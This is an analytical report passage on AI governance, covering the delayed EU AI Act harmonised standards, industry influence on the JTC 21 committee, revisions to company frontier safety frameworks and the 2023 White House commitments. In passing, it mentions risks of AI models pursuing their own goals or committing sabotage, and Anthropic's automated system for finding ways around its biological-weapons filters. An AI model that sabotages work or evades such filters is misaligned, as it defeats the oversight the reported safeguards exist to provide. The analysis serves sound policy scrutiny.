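In April 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute still expected the standards by early 2025. The first one, EN 18286, arrived eleven weeks after most of the high-risk duties were originally meant to begin, based on the announcement date in Ingenieros.es's *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The Commission had asked for standards on ten subjects, but according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), EN 18286 deals only with quality management, which the Act covers in Article 17.

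### How the delay became a reason to postpone the law

When the European Commission proposed the postponement, it cited the lack of harmonised standards, along with delays in appointing national authorities and a shortage of guidance. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said this was "not about backing down from the rules", as TRT World reported in *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The article also mentioned reports that large American and European technology companies had lobbied for looser rules.

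The final law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Lawmakers gave the same main reasons in its preamble, writing that delays in the standards and in setting up national authorities would raise the cost of complying by more than keeping the original date could justify.

Lawmakers dropped the part of the Commission's proposal that tied the start of the duties to the availability of standards. Under that proposal, duties for uses such as hiring would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that enough support was ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. A company that disliked the duties would have gained from every month of delay in the standards committee, up to that limit. The final law sets fixed dates, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension.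 But these are the latest dates the Commission had proposed, so finishing the standards early no longer brings the duties forward. A company could also still hope that further delays to the standards would persuade lawmakers to postpone the duties again.

The delay will have lasting effects because of an exemption for systems already on sale. A company that launches a hiring system before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The postponement gave companies sixteen more months to launch systems that qualify for this exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

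Companies could still legally meet the original August 2026 date despite the late standards, because harmonised standards are voluntary. A company may prove in other ways that it complies, though this costs more and leaves it less certain of the result. The lawyer Joerg Heidrich nevertheless considered the date practically impossible to meet, according to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues instead that the law demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU had only given itself more time.

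### Who sits on the committee

JTC 21 doesn't publish a list of its members. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who said they took part or whom others described as participants. Its *Bias baked in* (2025) gives their affiliations.

| Affiliation | People found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
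| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Business has a majority only if consultants count as business. Counting many of them that way seems reasonable, since some of the group's sources said large companies pay consultants to speak for them, but consultants don't have to reveal their clients. The list is also incomplete. The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200 and agreed that industry supplied most of them.

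National standards bodies, not these experts, vote on the finished drafts, after forming a position in their own committees. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry made up more than half of the French, British and Dutch committees, and that only two of the 89 British members came from civil society. A multinational can join the committee of every country where it has an office. One expert described people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Organisations representing workers, consumers, small firms and the environment have a right to take part at European level and receive some EU funding, but they have no vote.

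Business therefore has great influence over the standards, and probably controls several national votes. Without membership lists from the other countries, nobody can tell whether it controls the whole committee. Corporate Europe Observatory complained about this secrecy to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. The Ombudsman's decision of 25 November 2026, recorded in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration by the Commission. Two days later, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), she still called for more openness.

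### Obstruction or a late start

The best evidence that industry slowed the work is a dispute over quality management. American technology companies pushed JTC 21 to adopt an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. Other experts objected that it dealt with how an organisation runs itself, while the AI Act regulates products. It also treated risk as risk to the organisation, so a company could have weighed the danger to people's rights against its own profits. The committee eventually agreed to go through the text line by line, keep what fitted and replace the rest. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the dispute delayed the start of this work by more than a year.

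Some of the group's interviewees suspected that large companies were delaying on purpose because they prefer international standards, which contain fewer binding requirements. The companies did have a motive, but the investigation presents no direct evidence that they intended to delay, and a company that sincerely wanted one standard for the whole world would also have argued for ISO/IEC 42001. Quality management was the first subject on which the Commission cited a finished standard, so the dispute can't explain why the other subjects took even longer, unless similar disputes held them up.

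The timetable was unrealistic from the start. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 AI standards experts for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* and report that an ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months. The Commission's first deadline was 23 months after its request, but for most of that time the drafters were working from a law that legislators were still changing. The deadline fell only nine months after the Act entered into force. The first harmonised standard came about 26 months after entry into force, an ordinary pace for such work.

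The subject was also hard, because nobody had used European harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights. Earlier standards dealt with matters such as whether a toy catches fire. A shortage of people to write the text can also delay a standard, even if nobody obstructs it. James Davenport, who leads a JTC 21 working group, appealed for more experts in his slides *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* and marked the section on measuring bias "help welcomed".

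Wider participation can also delay standards. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that newcomers who couldn't attend regularly had reopened questions on which the experts had nearly agreed. This makes it hard to produce standards that are both prompt and independent of industry. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided that some late drafts could skip the final vote if national bodies had already approved them at the public comment stage. That December, the European Trade Union Confederation's (ETUC's) *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported on a new calendar with strict time limits for dealing with comments. Such limits save months, but they are hardest on participants with few staff, who are seldom large companies.

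The late start and the difficulty of the subject probably explain most of the delay, and the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 made it worse. The Commission could have depended less on the committee by writing the details itself, as "common specifications" under EU law. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* reports that Karen Yeung and a colleague recommend this for politically contested digital standards. Common specifications would take the drafting away from business, though the Commission would still need experts who understand the technology.

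### Hundreds of AI standards and the case for competition

The best available count of AI standards comes from the AI Standards Hub, a British database. Schiff analysed 517 entries in it, from bodies including ISO, the International Electrotechnical Commission and the engineers' association IEEE. The number of distinct standards is lower, because the database lists some versions of the same standard separately and includes projects without a draft. There are also guidelines on AI ethics, of which Jobin, Ienca and Vayena counted 84 in 2019 and Corrêa and colleagues reviewed 200 in 2023.

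These totals greatly overstate proliferation, because many of the standards cover different risks. A standard for speech recognition doesn't compete with one for driverless cars. Schiff also cites a study that found more than 250 technical standards in a single laptop. Having that many standards hasn't kept laptops off the market, but most of them exist to make parts work together, and firms follow such standards readily.

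Some lawyers see competition between standards as an advantage. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) argue that voluntary standards, written by consensus in bodies open to many interests, are the best realistic way to govern AI, though they call this a "second-best" solution. An ideal system would be democratic, expert, quick and cheap to enforce, but these qualities conflict, so they think it fairer to compare private standards with actual laws than with this ideal. They say private standards draw on people who know the technology, adapt faster and cross borders more easily. They add that several standards can run side by side, so that firms learn which practices work best.

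Mueller and Yoo concede that such standards aren't binding and that industry may capture the bodies that write them, but they think good institutional design and government support can manage both problems. Their point about speed has some merit, since EU legislators took three years to pass the AI Act after the Commission proposed it in 2021 (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025), and even a slow standard can take no longer than that.

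Their argument from competition is weaker for safety. Companies that try several ways of connecting a cable soon find out which works, and they all want to know. But they may settle on the cheapest way of preventing harm to strangers, unless customers, courts or regulators make them care about the result. Roberts and Ziosi draw the same distinction.

### Whether proliferation causes the delay

Roberts and Ziosi point out that no public dataset records which organisations have adopted which standards, so nobody can yet compare how promptly AI companies comply when they face one standard or several. Their interviewees described being overwhelmed by the number of options, but also said that few companies adopt international AI standards at all, partly because they have little to gain. A company with little to gain would probably delay even if there were only one standard.

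On the available evidence, the proliferation of standards accompanies delay more often than it causes it. The AI Act's duties were delayed mainly because standards were missing, not because there were too many, while the DNA companies produced two codes within a month when outsiders were watching. New subjects attract many standards and also take a long time to understand, so proliferation and slow compliance can easily occur together without one causing the other.

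The existence of ISO/IEC 42001 delayed work on its European counterpart. Duplicated audits surely take up firms' time too, though how much is unclear. EU lawmakers asked for new standards that would combine the AI Act's requirements with existing product rules and reduce repeated testing.

The new European standard on quality management, EN 18286, could provide a better test, because some companies already hold certificates for ISO/IEC 42001 and others don't. If the certified companies are slower to adopt EN 18286 than similar companies without a certificate, the older standard is probably delaying them. If they are faster, it has given them a head start.

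## How AI companies have rewritten their own safety frameworks

A company that writes its own safety framework can tighten or loosen its rules quickly because it doesn't have to wait for a committee. Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework, in less than three years. Because companies publish their frameworks, outsiders can compare successive versions, as researchers did with the forestry rulebooks.

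### How the frameworks spread

When Anthropic announced its policy in September 2023, no other AI company had anything like it. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, other developers pledged to publish frameworks too.

AI companies did tighten their voluntary standards. By late 2025 the industry had gone from no published policies on catastrophic risk to twelve, before any law required one. Anthropic says it built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, to meet its own policy's rule for models that might help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Some competitors built similar classifiers.

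The Seoul pledge was mild external pressure, and its effect was limited, since six signatories still had no framework. Two Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had neither signed the pledge nor published a framework.

### What the twelve frameworks promised

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve for the research organisation SaferAI, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework could score from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion, and a promise that a company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may consider" it. The scores therefore mostly measure how much a framework covers and how prescriptive it is.

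The overall scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. OpenAI came second with 33. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the best practice found at any company on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

G42 promised yearly outside audits, and Naver promised to test its models every three months or whenever their performance rose sixfold. OpenAI has a board committee that can reverse management's decisions. Each of these could become a benchmark for the rest of the industry, as in Sabel and colleagues' factory rankings. But promises are easier to make for companies whose models are further from being dangerous. Companies outside the leading five had the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that these companies may face less pressure to carry out what they write.

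The low scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark, based on practices that older industries developed over decades. Scoring also involves judgement, and SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. A bigger limitation is that the researchers scored only the text. They gave credit for having a danger threshold even if the company had set it too high to be useful, and they couldn't see whether companies did more than they wrote down or failed to keep their promises. For example, xAI promised to share the results of its safety tests but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

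### Softer wording at xAI and Google DeepMind

Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were working, so the researchers could compare the old wording with the new.

xAI published a draft in February 2025 and a final version in August. In the draft, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. In the final version, it wrote only that it "may" give approved outside testers unredacted copies of its publications. A commitment to notify law enforcement immediately became "we may notify". xAI also removed the draft's specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which it had released in July, exceeded those thresholds on tests of hacking ability.

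xAI deleted the thresholds a month after releasing a model that had passed them. The thresholds were in a draft, so xAI did not break a rule that was in force, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the revisions. The changes made the framework less prescriptive throughout, and the loss of outside testing also lowered the performance level.

Google DeepMind made more changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework.

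| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| AI that speeds up AI research | Gives doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example | "Substantially accelerating" progress, with no figure |
| Hacking | Two thresholds with numerical benchmarks | One shared definition |
| Safety case (a written argument that a model is safe) | Google DeepMind will update it | Google DeepMind may update it if necessary |
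| Monitoring after release | Lists four kinds of evidence to use | Describes monitoring only in general terms |
| Internal reviewers | Names three councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Competitors | No provision | Allows decisions based on added risk relative to competitors |

The first five changes made the framework less prescriptive. The last is a marginal-risk clause, which could lower the performance level if a competitor becomes careless. The framework's scope doesn't seem to have narrowed, since Google DeepMind's was the only one that covered all four risk areas the researchers looked for and would have ranked first on a count of topics alone.

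Some of this flexibility may be sensible, since a numerical threshold can turn out to measure the wrong thing, and a company that learns this should change it. It is less clear why Google DeepMind needed to stop naming its reviewers. However, the published comparison concentrates on changes that lowered scores, so it is better evidence that particular promises became weaker than that either framework did as a whole.

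### OpenAI and the behaviour of competitors

OpenAI's 2025 framework also has a marginal-risk clause, which applies to whether its safeguards are adequate. Stelling and colleagues found related provisions in other companies' frameworks. Meta's highest danger threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that only matches a competitor's dangerous model might not meet it.

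Such clauses make the downward spiral in the three-firm example possible. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has pointed out that fixed thresholds create the opposite problem by putting a careful company at a disadvantage when others proceed with weaker safeguards. Both concerns are reasonable. A clause would do less harm if it required proof that the competitor's model is dangerous and set minimum safeguards for every company.

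In other respects, OpenAI's framework is among the more specific. One of its thresholds is for an AI system that improves AI models by a full generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI also commits to halting development when a model reaches the highest danger level. But its leaders can make decisions without its safety advisory group, and they decide how much remaining risk to accept, subject to the board.

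OpenAI has also narrowed the scope of its framework by dropping a dedicated team effort to find new kinds of risk. An early test version included this effort because OpenAI thought its list of risks was almost certainly incomplete. The framework that Stelling and colleagues scored had no such process, and hardly any other company had one either.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's record is easier to follow because the company logs its changes. The table classifies the main changes, based on the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and the company's web page on earlier versions.

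| Version | Stricter | Looser |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Scope: a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Prescriptiveness: general aims replace fixed testing methods. Performance level: tests every six months instead of three |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Scope: a threshold for helping states' weapons programmes | Prescriptiveness: no promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
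| 2.2, May 2025 | None | Performance level: security no longer has to stop any sophisticated insider |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Scope: sabotage by AI systems. Prescriptiveness: regular risk reports | Scope: radiological and nuclear weapons removed. Performance level: the strongest future safeguards become recommendations |
| 3.1, early April 2026 | Mostly clarifications | Mostly clarifications |
| 3.2, late April 2026 | Prescriptiveness: an oversight trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | None |
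| 3.3, May 2026 | Unclear: a new definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Unclear, for the same reason |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Prescriptiveness: Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions | Scope: a narrower threshold for automated research. Performance level: fewer staff must receive the full risk reports |

Version 3.4 was still current in mid-November 2026. The trust in the table is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company from outside its board.

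Nearly every early revision added a topic and made the wording more flexible. The frameworks would therefore have seemed to improve steadily or decline steadily, depending on whether someone measured only their scope or only their prescriptiveness.

Several changes also followed a breach or came shortly before a rule would have taken effect. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed minor failures to follow its own policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and had designed its tests in one area without the safety margin the policy required. The new version of the policy extended the time allowed between rounds from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic explained that frequent deadlines had led to rushed testing, and that nobody yet knew how to calculate the margin reliably. Although these reasons come from experience and the company volunteered the breaches,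 a three-day delay is weak support for the longer interval.

In May 2025, Anthropic excluded more kinds of insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard must guard against. The standard applies to models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons, and Anthropic first put ASL-3 protections into use that same month. The company reasoned that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. That may be right, but Anthropic also had an interest in easing a standard it was about to have to meet.

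### What version 3.0 dropped

Anthropic wrote in its original policy that its system implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company still described the policy in similar terms in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

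Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) always included an exception to its safety commitments. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, traces how that exception grew. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. The company would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

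In February 2026 Anthropic removed the implied promise to pause. It also turned its own requirement to reach RAND SL4, a security level meant to stop foreign governments from stealing a model, into a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic would work towards the strongest safeguards and argue for them, but it no longer promised to have them in place before it went ahead.

### What it kept and added

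Anthropic did not remove any safeguard it was already using. It promised to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors did, and it kept its anonymous channel for staff complaints and its yearly outside review of whether it had followed its procedures.

Anthropic also added two kinds of publication. Every three to six months, it must publish a risk report that explains how dangerous it thinks its models are, including some it uses only internally, and why it is going ahead with them. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals and dates, which the company describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. If Anthropic justifies a decision largely by pointing to the risks competitors already create, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report.

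The new policy also has a matching clause, which works in the opposite direction to a marginal-risk clause. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it. This resembles the rule that every firm must match the best, but with two large exceptions. The clause doesn't cover safeguards that would cost Anthropic more than they cost the competitor, and Anthropic doesn't have to delay a model while it catches up.

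Anthropic makes stricter promises for models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, but these promises depend on what it knows about its competitors. The table compares these promises with the old policy.

| What Anthropic knows | Old policy | Policy since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No competitor is close to such a model | Strong safeguards or a pause | A strong case for safety or a delay |
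| All competitors with such models have strong safeguards | Strong safeguards or a pause | Match them or delay |
| A competitor has weak safeguards | May lower its own | Follow its own, more modest plans |
| It can't tell | Strong safeguards or a pause | Follow its own, more modest plans |

The bottom row makes the most difference. Under the old policy, the strict rule stayed in place when Anthropic was uncertain about competitors, unless it had evidence to relax the rule. Now the strict rule applies only if Anthropic has clear or strong evidence, and the company acknowledges that in many cases it won't have enough information to know which situation it is in. Barkett and colleagues described a similar shift in the burden of proof when writing about how safety rules weaken, but they had in mind a gradual change that nobody chooses, whereas Anthropic made this change deliberately and in writing.

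### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, it says, the careless ones set the pace of development and the careful one can no longer do safety research on advanced models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer.

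This is a serious problem, and the free-rider example shows why a single firm may struggle to keep a costly standard. But Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the situation "has not yet arisen" and says it wants to prepare for it. If the situation did arise, Anthropic could also have used the old exception. Anthropic therefore relaxed a rule because of a forecast, which outsiders can't check as they could a test result.

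Anthropic also argued that some future safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. It cited a report by RAND, an American research institute, which found that the highest security level, meant to stop the most capable governments, is not currently possible. This explains why Anthropic couldn't promise to reach that level, but not why it couldn't promise to wait, as the old policy called for in that situation.

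The argument from experience is stronger. Anthropic had expected its thresholds to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but as models approached a threshold, nobody could tell whether they had crossed it. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, which makes it hard to argue that the risk is low but doesn't prove that it is high. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

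According to Williams and Freund, the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to be candid, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. This incentive to hide a model's capabilities resembles the ratchet effect.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher, but that confidently ruling out that it had was becoming increasingly difficult. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to make a full written case that it had addressed the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, in version 3.0 of its safety framework, Anthropic replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the requirement.

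This timing fits both Anthropic's explanation and a less flattering one. If companies have an incentive to deny crossing thresholds, removing a threshold just before crossing it is a questionable solution. In Anthropic's favour, it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which served part of the same purpose without waiting for the threshold to be crossed.

The company's remaining reason was political. It had hoped that governments would step in by the time the hardest safeguards became necessary, but found that American politics had turned away from regulation and towards competitiveness. The pre-emption model predicts much the same result, with standards weakening when the threat of a law fades, but Anthropic's account gives a different reason. In that account, a careful firm gives up a burdensome promise because no law will make its competitors share the burden.

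### Honest correction or broken promise

Many critics considered the revision a broken promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the earlier commitments and that abandoning them made later agreements between companies and governments harder to trust. He also thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it wouldn't keep the commitments.

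Anthropic's defence is that it had always reserved the right to change the policy. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, makes this point in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but he concedes that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself. One reader replied in a comment there that almost every time he discussed the policy with employees, they told him it was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. His recollection is weak evidence by itself, but it matches the summary at the front of version 2.2, which called the policy a public commitment. The exception was in a footnote. Anthropic hadn't promised never to change the policy, but it had let people believe its promise was firmer than it was.

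Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more positive. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and really pause, keep the promise and use the exception, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last because using the exception would have tempted the company to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. They were also less troubled than others by the loss of the promise because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

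They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a costly, visible warning to governments, and a report that admits to high risk while defending the release won't have the same effect. They also listed promises that Anthropic could have made with little sacrifice, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases models above a certain level. These options weaken the claim that the company had to choose between an unrealistic promise and a mostly voluntary plan.

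Anthropic's new policy still commits it to publishing risk reports and maintaining its current protections, so thezvi goes slightly too far in calling the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". But Anthropic can rewrite these commitments, as it could those in every earlier version.

Version 3.0 does well on explanation, one of the tests for telling erosion from justified revision. Stelling and colleagues, who updated their study after it appeared, contrast its extensive public reasoning with the unexplained changes at other companies. It does less well on substitute safeguards, because risk reports only inform people about a danger that the safeguards Anthropic no longer promises would have reduced. Version 3.0 kept the protection against current models but eroded the promised protection against future ones.

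It is less clear whether other developers then loosened their own frameworks. Williams and Freund feared that they would use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to do so, without adding anything like its reports and roadmap. Many companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so they could also copy its removal of promises. SaferAI's scores don't show whether this happened because they cover frameworks from before February 2026. Until someone scores the later versions in the same way, Anthropic's revision is evidence about only one company.

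### The automated-research threshold

From February, one of the new policy's main thresholds was AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic defines this as two years of progress, at the earlier rate, in a single year. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the pace, the gain in one year would be nine times nine, or 81-fold.

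In July, version 3.4 narrowed the definition of the threshold. It no longer counts as crossed if AI tools are only offsetting a slowdown from other causes, even if progress would have been far slower without them. Anthropic said it wanted the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady overall pace of progress might simply continue.

METR then reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report, which covered models as they stood on 15 July, a week after the new definition took effect. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the company's private figures, while the public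 version gave only "less than a factor of 2". In Anthropic's example, an acceleration of 1.97 would mean a gain of about 76-fold, and the threshold is 81-fold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold after all. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. This counts against the suspicion that it had narrowed the definition to avoid ever meeting the threshold. It also gives some support to the argument about candour, since Anthropic declared the threshold met once doing so no longer meant it might have to pause.

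Under the declaration, if Anthropic heavily redacts a risk report on such a model, it must now let at least one outside reviewer see the full version. Anthropic also planned ambitious security research and a system for logging all critical AI development work. But Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, and the filing didn't specify which future models Anthropic had in mind.

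Outside review is one of the best features of the new policy because it lets somebody without a stake in the company check its reasoning, but for now the public gets only part of that benefit. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers go faster. That reason is both commercial and safety-related, so it is difficult for outsiders to judge.

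### A delay that no rule required

Anthropic has also postponed the start of training for its next advanced model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's security and alignment, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Its critics had expected such a delay to be less likely after the company dropped its pause promise. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that no security incident prompted the decision. The company moved dozens of employees to safety work and planned to move more than 100 others. It will review its progress in January and extend the delay if it isn't satisfied, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*.

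Here Anthropic was stricter in practice than its written framework required, whereas xAI, with its missing model card, did less than its framework called for. Under Version 3.1, Anthropic was explicitly free to pause even when no rule required it, and it used that freedom. Such a delay still differs from a rule because outsiders don't know what would have counted as satisfactory progress, so they have no clear basis for objecting if the company decides in January that it has made enough.

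Amodei also wants a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic intends to try a 14-day wait on its own. The gap fits the company's argument that it can take stronger measures only if its competitors must take them too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Anthropic's experience since 2023 suggests that requirements are easier to rely on than willingness.

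Anthropic's roadmap has a reasonable early record. By April 2026 the company had launched the ambitious security projects it had promised, though launching a project is an easy goal to meet. In October it met a harder goal almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), by building an automated system to find ways around its biological weapons filters. The goal was for the system to do at least as well as the outside researchers whom the company pays to report such weaknesses. Anthropic sets these goals and judges for itself whether it has met them, so outside checks would make the record more convincing.

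### When the law enforces a company's own words

A frontier safety framework stops being entirely voluntary when a government can punish a company for ignoring it. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues point out that it isn't clear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act also requires frontier developers to create and publish frameworks.

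This kind of enforcement could hold companies to their promises, since they can no longer quietly ignore them, but it could also lead them to promise less. Suppose a developer makes 20 specific promises and has a 5 per cent chance of breaking each one in a given year. If every breach brings the maximum fine, it can expect to pay $1 million a year. If it changes every "will" to "may", it can expect to pay nothing, because it can't breach a statement about what it may do. These sums matter little to a large AI company, but lawyers would notice the difference, and so would journalists reporting on a violation.

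xAI and Google DeepMind adopted softer wording before SB 53 came into force in January 2026, so their changes are weak evidence of this effect. The companies may have anticipated regulation, but competition or a wish for flexibility could explain the changes equally well.

Anthropic's case is better evidence. In December 2025, weeks before California's law took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. Stelling and colleagues scored its Responsible Scaling Policy instead because they considered it more comprehensive. In October 2026, thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relayed a complaint by Nathan Calvin, another critic, that the compliance framework was weaker and had no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. Under California's law, frameworks are expected to cover internal use.

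Anthropic says it keeps two documents because laws define catastrophic risk in their own ways, and it wants its main policy to focus on the dangers it considers most important. But this division may mean that regulators enforce the narrower compliance framework while the more ambitious main policy stays voluntary. If only the compliance framework counts under SB 53, Anthropic had no legal duty to justify dropping its pause promise. It explained the decision anyway, but a less forthcoming company could use the same arrangement to avoid explaining a similar change.

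Some promises also appear to be getting harder to reverse. Williams and Freund observe that the information in Anthropic's new risk reports looks broadly consistent with what SB 53 and the EU's code of practice already expect companies to report. The reports are therefore less of a concession than they first appear, because Anthropic had to gather much of the information anyway. The overlap also makes the reporting more durable, because a later management could stop publishing the reports but would still have to report to the authorities.

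The EU code leaves less room for vagueness than California's law because it sets criteria that a framework must meet. A company that replaced all its thresholds with "may consider" could comply with its own framework in California but would have trouble showing European officials that the framework was state of the art. The code also requires a change log, which would have made it harder for Google DeepMind to drop the names of its three councils without explanation. A company can decline to sign the code, but it must then show in another way that it complies with the AI Act.

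SaferAI kept its method fixed so that it could score later versions too. Researchers could use the same 65 criteria to test whether enforcement makes companies keep specific promises or encourages them to write vague ones, by comparing the documents that regulators enforce with the policies that companies maintain voluntarily. If specific promises disappear mainly from the enforced documents, enforcement is probably encouraging vagueness. If they survive there but disappear from the voluntary policies, enforcement is probably making companies keep them.

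## Joint AI pledges: what companies did and who will set the standards

AI developers have also made safety promises together, usually to governments. A company can reword its own framework but can't reword a joint pledge alone. Even so, the pledge restrains the company only if someone checks what it does afterwards. The White House collected the first major set of promises in 2023, and the British and South Korean governments collected another at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Six companies signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026.

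### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, accepted eight commitments in July 2023. Eight more joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Their promises included attacking their own models in tests to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards.

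The White House set up no system for checking progress. In August 2025, Wang, Huang and colleagues published the first comprehensive check, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taken word for word from the text, and looked for public evidence from each of the 16 companies up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

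The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13. Average scores on individual commitments varied even more.

| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Many companies make no such models; the eight that do averaged 84% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
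| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia |

The study also gives a figure of 22.9 per cent for model weights, but only 17 per cent matches its scores for individual companies.

Companies did well where keeping a promise also helped them sell products. All 16 described what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. But only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government, and only Google and Inflection showed that their trust and safety teams had enough resources or authority. Members of the timber and chemical programmes also did most where good behaviour cost them little.

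A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Publishing details of how a company guards its model weights could also help a thief. Silence about rewards for reporting flaws is harder to excuse, because people won't report flaws for a reward they don't know about.

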